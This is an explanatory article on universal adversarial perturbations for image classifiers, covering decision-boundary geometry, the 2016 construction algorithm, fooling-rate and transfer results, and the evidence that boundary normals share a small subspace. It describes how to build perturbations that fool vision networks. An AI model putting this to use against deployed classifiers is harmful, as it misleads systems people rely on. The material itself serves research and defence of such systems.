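# Correlated decision boundaries as an explanation for universal adversarial perturbations

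## Decision boundaries, minimal perturbations and the hypothesis

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single small vector that changes a classifier's answer on most inputs when added to them. The best-known examples are patterns that a person hardly notices in a photograph but that change the label a neural network gives to most photographs, including ones not used to compute the pattern. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) reported such patterns for networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Earlier work had already produced tiny perturbations that change an image's label, but an attacker had to compute a new one for each image.

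The explanation proposed when universal perturbations were discovered is geometric. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each answer, and the surfaces between the regions are its decision boundaries. If the boundary near one photograph resembles the boundary near another, a step that crosses the first will often cross the second. The pieces of boundary may face the same way or bend the same way, and the literature contains a version of the hypothesis for each.

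### Scores, regions and boundaries

An input made of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is about 150,000. A classifier with L classes computes L scores, f_1(x) to f_L(x), and labels x with the class that has the highest score. The region of class i is the set of inputs labelled i. Regions i and j meet where f_i(x) = f_j(x) and no other score is higher.

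Most of the theory uses the pairwise boundary, the set of all points where f_i = f_j, whatever the other scores are. This is because the full boundary can have a sharp corner where three regions meet, even if every score is linear, while each pairwise surface passes smoothly through the same point.

Experiments measure the size of a perturbation with two norms. The l2 norm of a vector v, written ‖v‖, is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value among its entries. A vector of 10,000 entries, each +1 or −1, has l-infinity norm 1 and l2 norm 100. A limit on the l-infinity norm caps the change to each pixel but not the number of pixels an attacker can change. The geometry below uses the l2 norm because it corresponds to ordinary distances and right angles.

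A vector v is a universal perturbation if its norm stays under a chosen limit and the label of x + v differs from the label of x for most inputs x. The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose label changes, whether or not the original label was correct.

### The minimal perturbation and its direction

The minimal perturbation r(x) is the shortest vector that moves x to the decision boundary, so its length ‖r(x)‖ is the distance from x to the boundary. The vector is perpendicular to the boundary at the point where it reaches it, so its direction shows how the boundary is oriented there.

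To see why, picture a sphere centred on x that grows until it first touches the boundary. The radius to the point of contact is r(x). If the boundary cut through the sphere at an angle there, part of it would lie inside, and the sphere would have touched it earlier. So the sphere and the boundary share a tangent plane, and r(x) is perpendicular to that plane because it is a radius of the sphere. Calculus gives the same result. Let F = f_j − f_i, where i is the current label of x and j is the rival class. Minimising ‖r‖² subject to F(x + r) = 0 gives r = λ∇F(x + r) for some number λ. The gradient ∇F, the vector of F's rates of change in each input dimension, is perpendicular to any surface on which F is constant, including the boundary, where F = 0.

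The result needs a smooth boundary and the l2 norm. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) note the norm requirement in *The Robustness of Deep Networks*. Many networks are built from piecewise linear functions, so their boundaries have creases. In their review of the field, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) argue that a smooth surface is still a fair description of these boundaries at a slightly coarser scale.

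For linear scores f_i(x) = w_i·x + b_i there is an exact formula. The shortest step from class i to the pairwise boundary with class j is

r = (f_i(x) − f_j(x)) (w_j − w_i) / ‖w_j − w_i‖²

and r(x) is the shortest such step over all rivals j. Deep networks have no such formula. A common substitute is DeepFool, a 2016 method that replaces the scores by linear approximations at the current point, takes the step above, and repeats until the label changes. Its answer is usually close to the shortest vector, without a guarantee. When an experimenter reports the normals of a deep network (the normal is the direction perpendicular to the boundary), they are estimates of this kind.

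### Why a random step has to be long

In most directions, reaching a nearby boundary takes a much longer step than the shortest one. Suppose the boundary is flat, with unit normal n, and lies at distance ‖r(x)‖ from x. A step of length t in a unit direction u moves only t(n·u) towards it. If the step can have either sign, the label changes once t reaches ‖r(x)‖ / |n·u|. The squared coordinates of a unit vector sum to 1, and for a random vector all d of them have the same average, so (n·u)² averages 1/d. The size of n·u is therefore typically about 1/√d, and the step must be about √d ‖r(x)‖ long.

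Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a more general result about the shortest label-changing vector inside a random subspace of m dimensions. For linear scores, its length is about √(d/m) ‖r(x)‖. A single random direction is the case m = 1, where the upper and lower bounds on the length are furthest apart; they are close together once m reaches a few hundred. The same scaling holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. On four image networks, with m between a quarter and a hundredth of d, the measured length averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. On ImageNet, a hundredth of d is some 1,500 dimensions, so these measurements are better evidence for the scaling than for the predicted length along a single random direction.

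The scaling mostly holds when the norm changes. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, found the same √d growth for noise measured in the l-infinity norm, provided the classifier's weight vector w is typical of a random direction. The growth disappears if the classifier uses only one coordinate, because the others are then irrelevant and random noise does almost as well as the best attack.

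An explanation has to account for these lengths. For ImageNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put √d ‖r(x)‖ at about 20,000 for most images, which implies a minimal perturbation of norm roughly 50. Their universal perturbation had norm 2,000 and changed the label of most images. It was about forty times as long as the minimal perturbation for a single image and a tenth as long as a random vector would need to be.

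They argued that no such vector could exist if the boundary's orientations near different images were uncorrelated, because the best universal vector would then be about as long as a random one. For example, if n inputs each lie at distance 1 from their own flat piece of boundary, and the normals to these pieces are mutually perpendicular, then a vector that moves every input to its piece needs a component of at least 1 along every normal. The shortest such vector is the sum of the unit normals, which has length √n. A d-dimensional space can hold d perpendicular normals, and with that many the shared vector has length √d, which is no improvement over a random vector.

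### A linear classifier in 10,000 dimensions

The opposite extreme is a classifier whose normals are all the same. An example is a linear classifier with two classes, where w·x + b is positive for class A and negative for class B. The boundary is a single hyperplane. Let d = 10,000, and let every input lie at distance 1 from the hyperplane, half of them on each side.

A random vector needs a norm on the order of 100, since √10,000 = 100. The exact norm varies widely because the component of a random unit vector along the normal differs from draw to draw. Half of all random directions need a norm above about 148, and one in twenty needs a norm of nearly 1,600 or more. A perturbation along the shared normal n = w/‖w‖ needs a norm of only 1. Spread evenly over the pixels, that is a change of 0.01 in each, compared with about 1 for a random vector of norm 100.

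But n points towards class A. A step slightly longer than 1 along n moves every input of class B across the sheet and every input of class A from distance 1 to about distance 2. A step along −n has the reverse effect. Neither step changes more than half of the labels, however long it is.

For this reason, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) distinguish universal perturbations from universal directions in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*. A universal perturbation is a single vector v that changes most labels. A universal direction only requires that, for most inputs, either v or −v changes the label, and which one does may vary by input. The linear classifier has a universal direction that works on every input, but no universal perturbation that works on more than half. In general, if v or −v succeeds on some share of the inputs, one of the two must succeed on at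 least half that share. A proof that a universal direction exists therefore guarantees a fooling rate of only about 50%, which does not fully explain the 2016 rates of about 78% to 94%.

### The first form: correlated normals

The first form of the hypothesis places real networks between the two extremes above. The normals near different inputs are correlated, though not identical as in the linear case, and most of them lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input space. A vector in that subspace has a sizeable component along many normals at once, so it can reach the boundary near many inputs without being very long. In the 2016 paper, the claim is only that universal perturbations are "partly due" to such a subspace.

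The usual test collects the unit normals of many inputs as the columns of a matrix and computes its singular values. Each singular value measures how much of the columns is captured by one direction, called a singular vector. The first singular vector captures as much as any one direction can, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains while staying perpendicular to the earlier ones. If 1,000 normals are identical, the first singular value is √1,000, about 31.6, and the rest are zero, whereas if they are all perpendicular to each other, every singular value is 1. A steep fall in the singular values therefore indicates that the normals are correlated. The leading singular vectors span a space called the normal subspace below.

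However, singular values do not depend on the signs of the normals. In the linear example, the normals of class A inputs point in the opposite direction to those of class B inputs, yet the matrix still has only one nonzero singular value. A steep fall in the singular values is therefore evidence for universal directions, but a universal perturbation with a high fooling rate requires something more. Either most normals must also point to the same side, as they might if most inputs were close to the same neighbouring class, or something other than a flat boundary must contribute to the fooling rate.

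Several findings would count against this form of the hypothesis. The singular values of a vulnerable network's normals might fall no faster than those of random vectors. Vectors drawn from the normal subspace might fool the network no more often than vectors drawn from the whole space. The strongest evidence against it would be a universal perturbation that lies almost entirely outside the normal subspace, since its success would depend little on the shared normals.

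### The second form: shared positive curvature

The second form of the hypothesis, which the 2017 analysis introduced, is that the boundaries near different inputs are positively curved along the same few directions, and that universal perturbations lie along these directions. A boundary is positively curved along a direction if it bends towards the input on both sides of its nearest point, as the wall of a round room does for someone standing inside. A sideways step in that direction then reaches the boundary sooner than if it were flat.

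Let x be at distance 1 from the boundary, and let the boundary follow a circle of radius R in the plane that contains r(x) and a perpendicular direction v. A step along v reaches the circle at length √(2R − 1), whereas it would never reach a flat boundary. For R = 50 this length is just under 10, a tenth of what a random vector needs in the 10,000-dimensional example. A step along −v reaches the circle at the same length, so with a curved boundary the linear classifier's limit of one half no longer applies.

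Geometry also limits how sharply the boundary can bend. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) states that, at the boundary point nearest to x, the radius of a positive curve cannot be smaller than the distance to x, or some other point would be nearer. A sideways step to the boundary is therefore never shorter than ‖r(x)‖. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues caution that a curved boundary is not in general easier to attack than a flat one, because ease of attack depends on the distance to the boundary. Curvature helps a universal perturbation only where the boundary curves along the same direction for many inputs.

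Measuring the boundary's curvature requires the Hessian H, the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives of F, which describes how the gradient changes in each direction. For a unit vector v tangent to the boundary, the curvature along v is vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖. If F is the rival class's score minus the current class's, this value is positive when the boundary bends towards x. The eigenvectors of H restricted to the tangent plane include the directions of greatest and least curvature. Averaging these restricted Hessians over many inputs helps identify directions along which the boundary bends the same way near most of them.

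Published formulas for curvature differ, and the signs they give are more reliable than the magnitudes. The 2017 analysis omits the division by ‖∇F‖, which changes the magnitude of each curvature but not its sign. Paiton and colleagues tested a later formula, from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis, on spheres, where every curvature equals one over the radius. They found large errors.

The second form would be less plausible if the boundary were flat or negatively curved along the universal perturbations that work, or if each input had its own curved directions with little overlap. It would also be less plausible if universal perturbations of the same size still worked after training had removed the shared curvature. The boundary can be flat along random directions without contradicting the hypothesis, which requires it to bend in only a few. In their 2017 review, Fawzi and colleagues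 describe boundaries that look almost straight in random cross-sections and bend sharply in a few chosen ones.

The measurements of Paiton and colleagues are harder to relate to the hypothesis. Near 50 test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the boundary of an ordinarily trained network tended to have negative mean curvature, although every boundary point they examined had directions of both positive and negative curvature. An average over some 3,000 directions can easily be negative while a handful are strongly positive. Mean curvature also tended to be negative within the ten directions in which they had found the boundary closest to each image, which fits the hypothesis less well. But they chose those directions separately for each image, so the result does not show how the boundary curves along directions that images share.

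## The original image experiments and the algorithm behind them

Both forms of the hypothesis are meant to explain the same measurements, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues released in 2016 and published at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2017. The six networks they attacked date from 2012 to 2015 and are now outdated, but they matter here because the geometric explanation was developed from experiments on them.

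### The algorithm

The algorithm takes a set X of images, a classifier, a norm limit ξ and a target fooling rate. It starts with v = 0 and goes through the images in X one at a time. For each image x_i it does the following:

1. Compare the label of x_i + v with the label of x_i. If they differ, v already fools this image, so move on to the next.
2. Otherwise, find the shortest extra vector Δv_i that gives x_i + v + Δv_i a different label from x_i.
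3. Replace v by v + Δv_i.
4. If the new v exceeds the norm limit, replace it by the nearest vector that does not.

After each pass the algorithm measures the fooling rate over X. It stops if the rate has reached the target and otherwise begins another pass.

Under an l2 limit, the correction in step 4 shrinks v to length ξ and keeps its direction. Under an l-infinity limit, it clips every entry to the range from −ξ to ξ, which usually changes the direction.

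Step 2 uses DeepFool, the method of repeated linear approximation. The approximations often converge to a point on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) lengthen the final vector by 2% to carry the image across. The search starts from x_i + v rather than x_i, so each update to v after the first depends on the boundary near an image that v has already moved. The finished vector is therefore not just the sum of the images' minimal perturbations. In the 2016 paper's test on one network, CaffeNet, such a sum fooled far fewer images than the universal perturbation did at comparable lengths.

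A later step can also undo an earlier one. Suppose images A and B each lie at distance 1 from a flat boundary, with opposite normals n and −n. The step for A moves v from 0 to n. The step for B must then be −2n, which leaves v at −n and returns A to its original label. Further passes move v back and forth between n and −n. Perpendicular normals avoid this conflict, but v then grows slowly. If every step had length 50, roughly the minimal perturbation on ImageNet, v would reach length 2,000 after 40 steps in the same direction, but would need 1,600 steps if they were mutually perpendicular.

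Dai and Shu (2019), in *Fast-UAP*, built a faster variant on this observation. It looks for the label-changing step best aligned with the current v, even if that step is not the shortest. This raised the fooling rate by an average of 6.6 percentage points across seven networks. Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, instead changed the features in the network's last layers and reached fooling rates of 91.5% to 98.5% on six networks under the usual l-infinity limit. The 2016 rates, which came from one fairly simple procedure, are therefore not the highest that a vector of this size can achieve.

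The algorithm doesn't use an image's true label or target a particular wrong one. It looks for any universal perturbation within the limit, not the smallest one. It is slow by later standards. *Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri and Garg, 2017) timed the original code at about one hour for the smallest networks and nearly four hours for GoogLeNet, on a single graphics processor.

### Fooling rates on ImageNet

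For each network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put 10,000 ImageNet training images into X, an average of ten per class. They then tested the vector on the 50,000 validation images, none of which were used to build it. They limited the vector's norm to 2,000 in l2 and 10 in l-infinity. An average validation image has norms of about 50,000 and 250, so either limit is about 4% of the image's norm, and the change is hard to see.

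The l∞ limit allows longer vectors than the l2 limit. With about 150,000 entries, a vector whose entries are all +10 or −10 has an l2 norm of nearly 3,900, almost twice the l2 limit.

The 2016 paper reports that random vectors of l2 norm 2,000 change 10% of labels on CaffeNet, but gives no other figure for random vectors. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tested random noise bounded in l-infinity norm on all six networks, with values drawn uniformly between −10 and 10. Their results are in the last column of the table, and the other columns are from the 2016 paper.

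| Network | l2, images in X | l2, unseen images | l-infinity, images in X | l-infinity, unseen images | Random noise (Mopuri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.4% | 85.6% | 93.1% | 93.3% | 12.9% |
| VGG-F | 85.9% | 87.0% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 12.6% |
| VGG-16 | 90.7% | 90.3% | 78.5% | 78.3% | 8.6% |
| VGG-19 | 86.9% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 8.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.9% | 82.0% | 80.8% | 78.9% | 10.3% |
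| ResNet-152 | 89.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 84.0% | 9.0% |

On unseen images, universal perturbations with a limited l-infinity norm have fooling rates of 77.8% to 93.7%, six to ten times the rates for random noise. The comparison slightly favors the universal perturbations, because uniformly drawn noise has an l2 norm of about 2,200 and a universal perturbation under the same l-infinity limit can have a larger one. That difference is far too small to explain the gap in fooling rates.

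The rates on unseen images are at most 2.4 percentage points below those on the images in X, and for VGG-F in the l2 norm the rate on unseen images is higher. So the vectors' effect depends on something that is also present near images the algorithm never processed, not on peculiarities of the 10,000 images in X.

The choice of norm affects which networks look most vulnerable. VGG-16 has the highest fooling rate under the l2 norm and nearly the lowest under l-infinity, whereas CaffeNet and VGG-F are fooled less often under l2 than under l-infinity. Describing the boundary in ordinary distances and angles does not by itself predict this change in ranking.

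A fooling rate also differs from an error rate because it counts changed labels, whether or not they were right. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported in the DeepFool paper that CaffeNet mislabels 42.6% of the unperturbed validation images and GoogLeNet 31.3%. Some of the changed labels were therefore wrong to begin with, and a few may have become right. But if 93.3% of CaffeNet's labels change and only 42.6% were wrong, at least 50.7% of all images must go from a right label to a wrong one.

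Dai and Shu replicated the main result by running the 2016 algorithm with the same numbers of images and the same l-infinity limit on seven networks, including three from the original set. The fooling rates ranged from 76.1% to 87.0%. The rates for VGG-16 and VGG-19 were within two points of the original figures, while GoogLeNet's was eight points higher.

### How few images the algorithm needs

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also varied the size of X for GoogLeNet. A vector computed from only 500 images, one for every two classes, still fooled the network on more than 30% of the validation set. If the boundary near each image were oriented independently of the rest, a vector fitted to 500 images should do no better on new ones than random noise, which fools the network on about 10%. This is direct evidence that the boundary's orientation near a few hundred images is correlated with its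 orientation near thousands of others, including images from classes not represented in X.

Mopuri and Garg repeated the test on three networks with between 500 and 10,000 images, and the fooling rate rose steadily with the number of images on each network. In a small student replication, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset*, Radji (2022) used 1,000 images and a network with 20 classes. The algorithm stalled at a fooling rate of 56%, short of its 80% target. On the whole validation set, a vector of norm 2,000 fooled about 40% of images, while a random vector fooled as many only at a norm of 10,000.

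The need for thousands of images seems to come mostly from the algorithm. Ye and colleagues built vectors from 32 images, randomly rotated and flipped for variety, and achieved fooling rates between 88% and 97% on the validation set. This is stronger evidence for the hypothesis than the 2016 result, because 32 images can cover at most 32 of the 1,000 classes.

The kind of image in X also matters. When Mopuri and Garg filled X with scene photographs from Places-205, the vectors fooled the ImageNet-trained CaffeNet on 73.1% of ImageNet images but GoogLeNet on only 28.2%. For GoogLeNet, at least, the vector relies largely on features specific to the boundary near the kind of image it has to fool.

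### Transfer between networks

A universal perturbation built for one network also fools others. The table shows the 2016 results in the l-infinity norm. Each row is a network the algorithm attacked, and each column is a network tested on the perturbed images.

| Built for | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% | 63.4% | 55.8% | 56.5% | 63.4% |
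| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 77.8% | 64.0% | 57.2% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 93.7% | 71.8% | 48.4% | 47.4% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 74.0% | 93.3% | 47.7% | 48.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2% | 39.8% | 46.2% | 43.8% | 78.9% | 45.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0% | 45.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 84.0% |

The average over the 30 pairs of different networks is 52%, and even the lowest figure, 39.2%, is about four times what random noise achieves. Transfer is strongest within two pairs of similar networks: VGG-16 and VGG-19, which differ mainly in depth, and CaffeNet and VGG-F, which both have eight layers. The vectors built for VGG-16 and VGG-19 transfer best overall, fooling every other network on at least 55% and 53% of images respectively. Transfer is not symmetric. VGG-16's vector fools ResNet-152 on 63.4% of images, but ResNet-152's fools VGG-16 on only 47.0%.

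These transfer rates are less stable than the fooling rates on the attacked network. In Dai and Shu's repetition, GoogLeNet's vector fooled the other six networks on only 17% to 23% of images, although it fooled GoogLeNet itself more often than the 2016 vector did. The vectors built for the other networks had transfer rates between 34% and 70%. Evidently, a network can have several universal perturbations that work equally well on it but have quite different effects on other networks.

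Correlations within one network's decision boundary can explain why one vector works on many images, but they can explain its transfer to a second network only if the two boundaries share some directions. The six networks might share directions because they all learned from the same photographs, or because they are all convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters across the whole image. Ye and colleagues found that their vectors for convolutional networks fooled vision transformers, which compare patches of an image with one another instead of using such filters, on only 13% to 32% of images. The transformers had also learned from ImageNet, so common training data is not enough for strong transfer.

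### Many vectors for one network

A network has more than one universal perturbation. The algorithm's result depends on the order in which it processes the images, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used five random orders to build five perturbation vectors for GoogLeNet. They then computed the cosine of the angle between each pair (the normalised inner product), which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine never exceeded 0.1, so the vectors in every pair were at least 84 degrees apart.

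The low values rule out the possibility that every successful run finds the same direction, but the vectors could still be related. Two random vectors in 150,000 dimensions typically have an inner product of magnitude about 0.003, so a value near 0.1 would be far larger than expected by chance. Random vectors confined to the same 100-dimensional space typically have inner products of magnitude about 0.1. The reported bound is therefore compatible with vectors scattered through a small shared subspace, but it isn't enough to establish that they are.

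The five vectors also look alike when enlarged for display. Vectors can look alike and still have a small inner product, because the inner product compares them pixel by pixel. For example, a pattern of smooth stripes shifted by a quarter of its period is perpendicular to the original, yet a person would call it the same pattern. The vectors' appearance varies more between networks. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Survey* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) describes coarse patterns for VGG-16 and VGG-19 and much finer ones for GoogLeNet and ResNet-152.

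### Dominant classes

The new labels are spread unevenly over the 1,000 classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with a point for each class and an arrow from class i to class j if most images of class i received label j after the perturbation. The graph had separate pieces, and most arrows in each piece led to a single class, which they called a dominant label. One of the two pieces they illustrate connects household objects such as microwaves, refrigerators, wardrobes and pillows.

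The algorithm does not target particular classes. Each DeepFool step moves toward the nearest decision boundary, and any change of label counts as success. The 2016 paper suggests that dominant classes occupy large regions of the image space but does not measure those regions, and later work has proposed other explanations for their dominance.

The graph shows which label is most common for each original class, not what share of all images a dominant class receives. Ye and colleagues measured that share for their own vectors and found that the most frequent label covered 35% to 93% of perturbed images, depending on the network. Their method gathers the features of different images together, so the labels produced by the 2016 vectors may be less concentrated.

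The first form of the hypothesis explains a high fooling rate only if most normals point to the same side. They could well do so if most images had the same class nearby. The dominant classes in the graph fit that account but do not confirm it, because the graph shows where images end up after a step about forty times as long as the minimal perturbation. The class an image reaches after such a step need not be the one that was nearest at the start.

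### Retraining on perturbed images

In the last experiment, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to remove VGG-F's vulnerability to universal perturbations. They computed ten of these perturbations for the network and trained it for five more passes over the training data. Each training image had an even chance of staying unchanged or receiving one of the ten. They kept the direction of the chosen perturbation but scaled it for each image to the smallest size that changed the predicted label, since this led to less overfitting than adding it at full length.

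They then ran the algorithm again on the retrained network. The new vector fooled it on 76.2% of validation images, down from 93.7%. A second round of retraining, with ten new vectors and five more passes, gave a rate of 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%. The network's error rate on unperturbed images rose slightly.

*A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) attributes the small gain from retraining to the fixed pool of ten vectors. The network learns to resist those ten, but an attacker can compute a new one against the retrained network. Later defences therefore update the vectors during training.

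The result is ambiguous evidence for the geometric explanation. If the network's vulnerable directions fill a subspace of a hundred or more dimensions, ten vectors cover only a small part of it, and the algorithm can find another in the rest. But retraining might equally have removed the old shared directions while new ones formed. Distinguishing these possibilities would require comparing the boundary's normals or curvature before and after retraining, and the 2016 results include only fooling rates.

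### What an explanation has to cover

The experiments leave an explanation with these regularities to account for:

- A vector with 4% of an image's norm changes most labels, while a random vector of similar size changes about one in ten.
- The vector works almost as well on new images as on those in X, and a few hundred images are enough to do much better than chance.
- A single network has many such vectors, and they can be nearly perpendicular to one another.
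- Vectors built for one network fool others, more often when the designs are similar.
- Perturbed images collect in a few classes that nobody chose in advance.
- Retraining against particular vectors lowers the fooling rate only modestly.

Correlated boundaries bear most directly on the first three, and the same paper gives evidence for them with a singular-value analysis of the normals. Explaining transfer also requires assuming that separately trained networks develop similar boundaries. Explaining the dominant classes requires a reason why the shared directions lead to some labels and not others.

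## Evidence that boundary normals lie in a small subspace

The 2016 paper's evidence for correlated normals comes from one network, CaffeNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared a universal perturbation with other vectors of the same length, measured how the normals near different images are related, and tested a random vector from the space the normals share.

### Other vectors of the same length

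*Universal adversarial perturbations* reports CaffeNet's fooling rate for five kinds of perturbation, each scaled to a range of l2 norms. These were a universal perturbation computed for an l2 limit of 2,000, random vectors, the minimal perturbation of one randomly picked image, the sum of the minimal perturbations of the images in X, and the average ImageNet image. At norm 2,000, the universal perturbation fooled the network on 85% of validation images and random vectors fooled it on 10%. The other three also did much worse than the universal perturbation.

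The low rate for random vectors is expected, since they need a norm of about 20,000 to fool the classifier on most images. The comparison rules out the possibility that the normals near all images point the same way, because the minimal perturbation of any one image would then fool the classifier on most of the others once scaled to norm 2,000. It doesn't show whether the shared property is orientation or curvature.

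### The matrix of normals

To examine the normals directly, they computed the minimal perturbation r(x) for images in the validation set and assembled the matrix

N = [ r(x_1)/‖r(x_1)‖ … r(x_n)/‖r(x_n)‖ ]

with one column per image. Dividing by the length leaves only the direction, so an image far from the boundary counts no more than one close to it. Because each column has length 1, the squared singular values of N add up to n. The sum of the first k squares, divided by n, is therefore the share of the normals' squared length that lies in the span of the first k singular vectors.

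As a baseline, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues filled the columns of a matrix with vectors drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. Such vectors are nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, so no direction captures much more of them than any other. With 10,000 random columns in 150,000 dimensions, every singular value lies between about 0.74 and 1.26. The singular values of CaffeNet's normals fell much faster, and they concluded that a subspace with far fewer than d dimensions contains most of the normals.

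That subspace is small only compared with the input space. In a linear classifier with L classes, every normal is a difference of two weight vectors, so the normals span at most L − 1 dimensions, or 999 for ImageNet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) noted that the normals of deep networks typically span more dimensions than there are classes. The singular values have no sharp cut-off, and *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) describes them as long-tailed.

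Dohmatob and colleagues also proved a bound for two-class classifiers that connects the singular values to individual inputs. Let s_k be the share of squared length in the first k directions. The fraction of inputs whose normal has a component of at least α inside the subspace is then at least

1 − (1 − s_k)/(1 − α²)

for any α below √s_k. If the first k directions hold 90% of the squared length, at least 87% of the normals have a component of 0.5 or more in the subspace. The reason is a simple average: if normals have 10% of their squared length outside the subspace on average, few of them can have 75% outside. The theorem uses the gradient at the input itself, which has the same direction as the normal if the gradient changes little on the way to the boundary.

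### A random vector from the normal subspace

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested whether the correlation helps to fool the network, since the fall in the singular values does not establish this by itself. They drew a random vector of norm 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images that had not been used to compute the singular vectors. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of these images, compared with 10% for random vectors from the whole input space.

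The subspace helps because it has so few dimensions. In 150,000 dimensions, a random vector of norm 2,000 typically has a component of about 5 along any fixed direction, but reaching the boundary takes a component of about 50. If the vector is confined to 100 dimensions, its typical component along a direction in that space is about 200. It can therefore easily reach the boundary near any image whose normal lies mostly in the subspace, provided it points towards the boundary.

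The same vector had to serve for all the images. Dohmatob and colleagues instead define the fooling rate of a subspace as the share of inputs that at least one vector in it can fool. This is a much weaker requirement because the vector can differ from input to input. By the √(d/m) rule of Fawzi and colleagues, the best vector for a typical image in a completely random 100-dimensional subspace has a norm of about 20,000/√100, or 2,000. A subspace can therefore have a high fooling rate in this sense even if the normals near different images are unrelated.

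Dohmatob and colleagues also computed gradient directions at 1,000 examples, found the single direction in which these varied most, and applied it to a separate test set. In three small two-class problems, including telling handwritten 0s from 8s, this direction accounted for far more of the variation than any other, and the fooling rate rose quickly with the length of the step. But they counted only inputs that started in one of the two classes, so the same sign of the vector could work for nearly all of them, which isn't guaranteed with 1,000 classes.

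### New images and fitted images

The 38% figure is evidence of shared geometry because the images were new. A vector can fool the images used to compute it even if their boundaries share no geometry. If n inputs each lie at distance r from a flat piece of boundary and their normals are mutually perpendicular, the sum of their minimal perturbations moves all n to the boundary and has length only r√n. At the typical ImageNet distance of 50, a vector of norm 2,000 could fool 1,600 images in this way.

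If a new input's normal is unrelated to the first n, the component of this sum along that normal is typically r√(n/d), the same as for a random vector of equal length. For n = 1,600 this is about 5, a tenth of what is needed to cross the new input's boundary. The fooling rate would be 100% on the fitted images and no better than chance on new ones.

Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, obtained a similar result with a real network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Fort used gradient descent to find one perturbation that sends every image in a batch to its own randomly chosen class. This succeeded for every image in batches of up to about 160. Because the targets were mostly different, the images did not have to share a boundary or a direction across it. The method worked about equally well on images of pure noise, and in a separate test it worked better on a network trained on shuffled labels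 than on one trained on the real labels. Fort's explanation is that each image is surrounded by so many class regions (a number with about a hundred digits) that some perturbation will move every image into its target class. The perturbations were larger than usual in the l-infinity norm.

A high fooling rate on the fitted images becomes informative once there are enough of them. If the normals were perpendicular, fooling 85% of 10,000 images would take a perturbation with a norm of about 4,600, so even the 2016 rates on X itself are hard to reconcile with unrelated normals. Unlike the inference from unseen images, however, this one assumes flat boundaries and a typical distance of 50 from image to boundary.

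Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that the subspace also explains why a universal perturbation can be built from so few images. If the normals lie near a space of a hundred or so dimensions, a few hundred of them are enough to locate it, and most new normals will lie near it too. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026), a paper on neural networks that decode radio signals, proves a similar guarantee for the leading direction. Its bound on the estimation error shrinks as 1/√N with the number of samples N, and is smaller when the gap between the first and second eigenvalues is larger. If the normals are perpendicular to each other, the eigenvalues are equal and there is no leading direction to estimate. The bound is loose enough that, even if the gap is half the sum of all the eigenvalues, it takes about 8,300 unit normals in 150,000 dimensions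 to guarantee an error below 30 degrees with 95% confidence.

### Many directions at one input

Measurements of "adversarial subspaces" address a different question. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measures how many mutually perpendicular vectors of limited length each change the label of a single input. The method treats the network's loss, the quantity that training minimises, as linear near the input, and relies on a lemma that at most 1/α² perpendicular unit vectors can each have a component of α or more along a given direction. The lemma holds because the squared components of a unit vector along perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. The same fact gives the length r√n in the example above, where one perturbation needs a large enough component along each of many normals, rather than many perturbations each needing one along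 a single gradient.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Tramèr and colleagues used vectors of norm 5 and found an average of 44 such directions per input for a fully connected network. About 25 of these also fooled a second network. Random vectors of norm 5 from the span of these directions fooled the first network in 99% of cases and the second in 89%. With two convolutional networks, the averages were only 15 and 2. The method works for the l2 norm. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) later added a construction for the l-infinity norm.

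These counts give little evidence about whether different inputs share a normal, because they depend on the ratio of the permitted norm to the distance from the boundary. A two-class linear classifier has the same normal everywhere, and an input at distance 1 from its boundary has 25 mutually perpendicular directions in which a step of norm 5 reaches the boundary. If each input instead had its own normal, perpendicular to all the others, every input would still have 25 such directions, but no short vector would work on many inputs. For a flat boundary and the ImageNet figures of 2,000 for the norm and 50 for the distance, the count would be 1,600.

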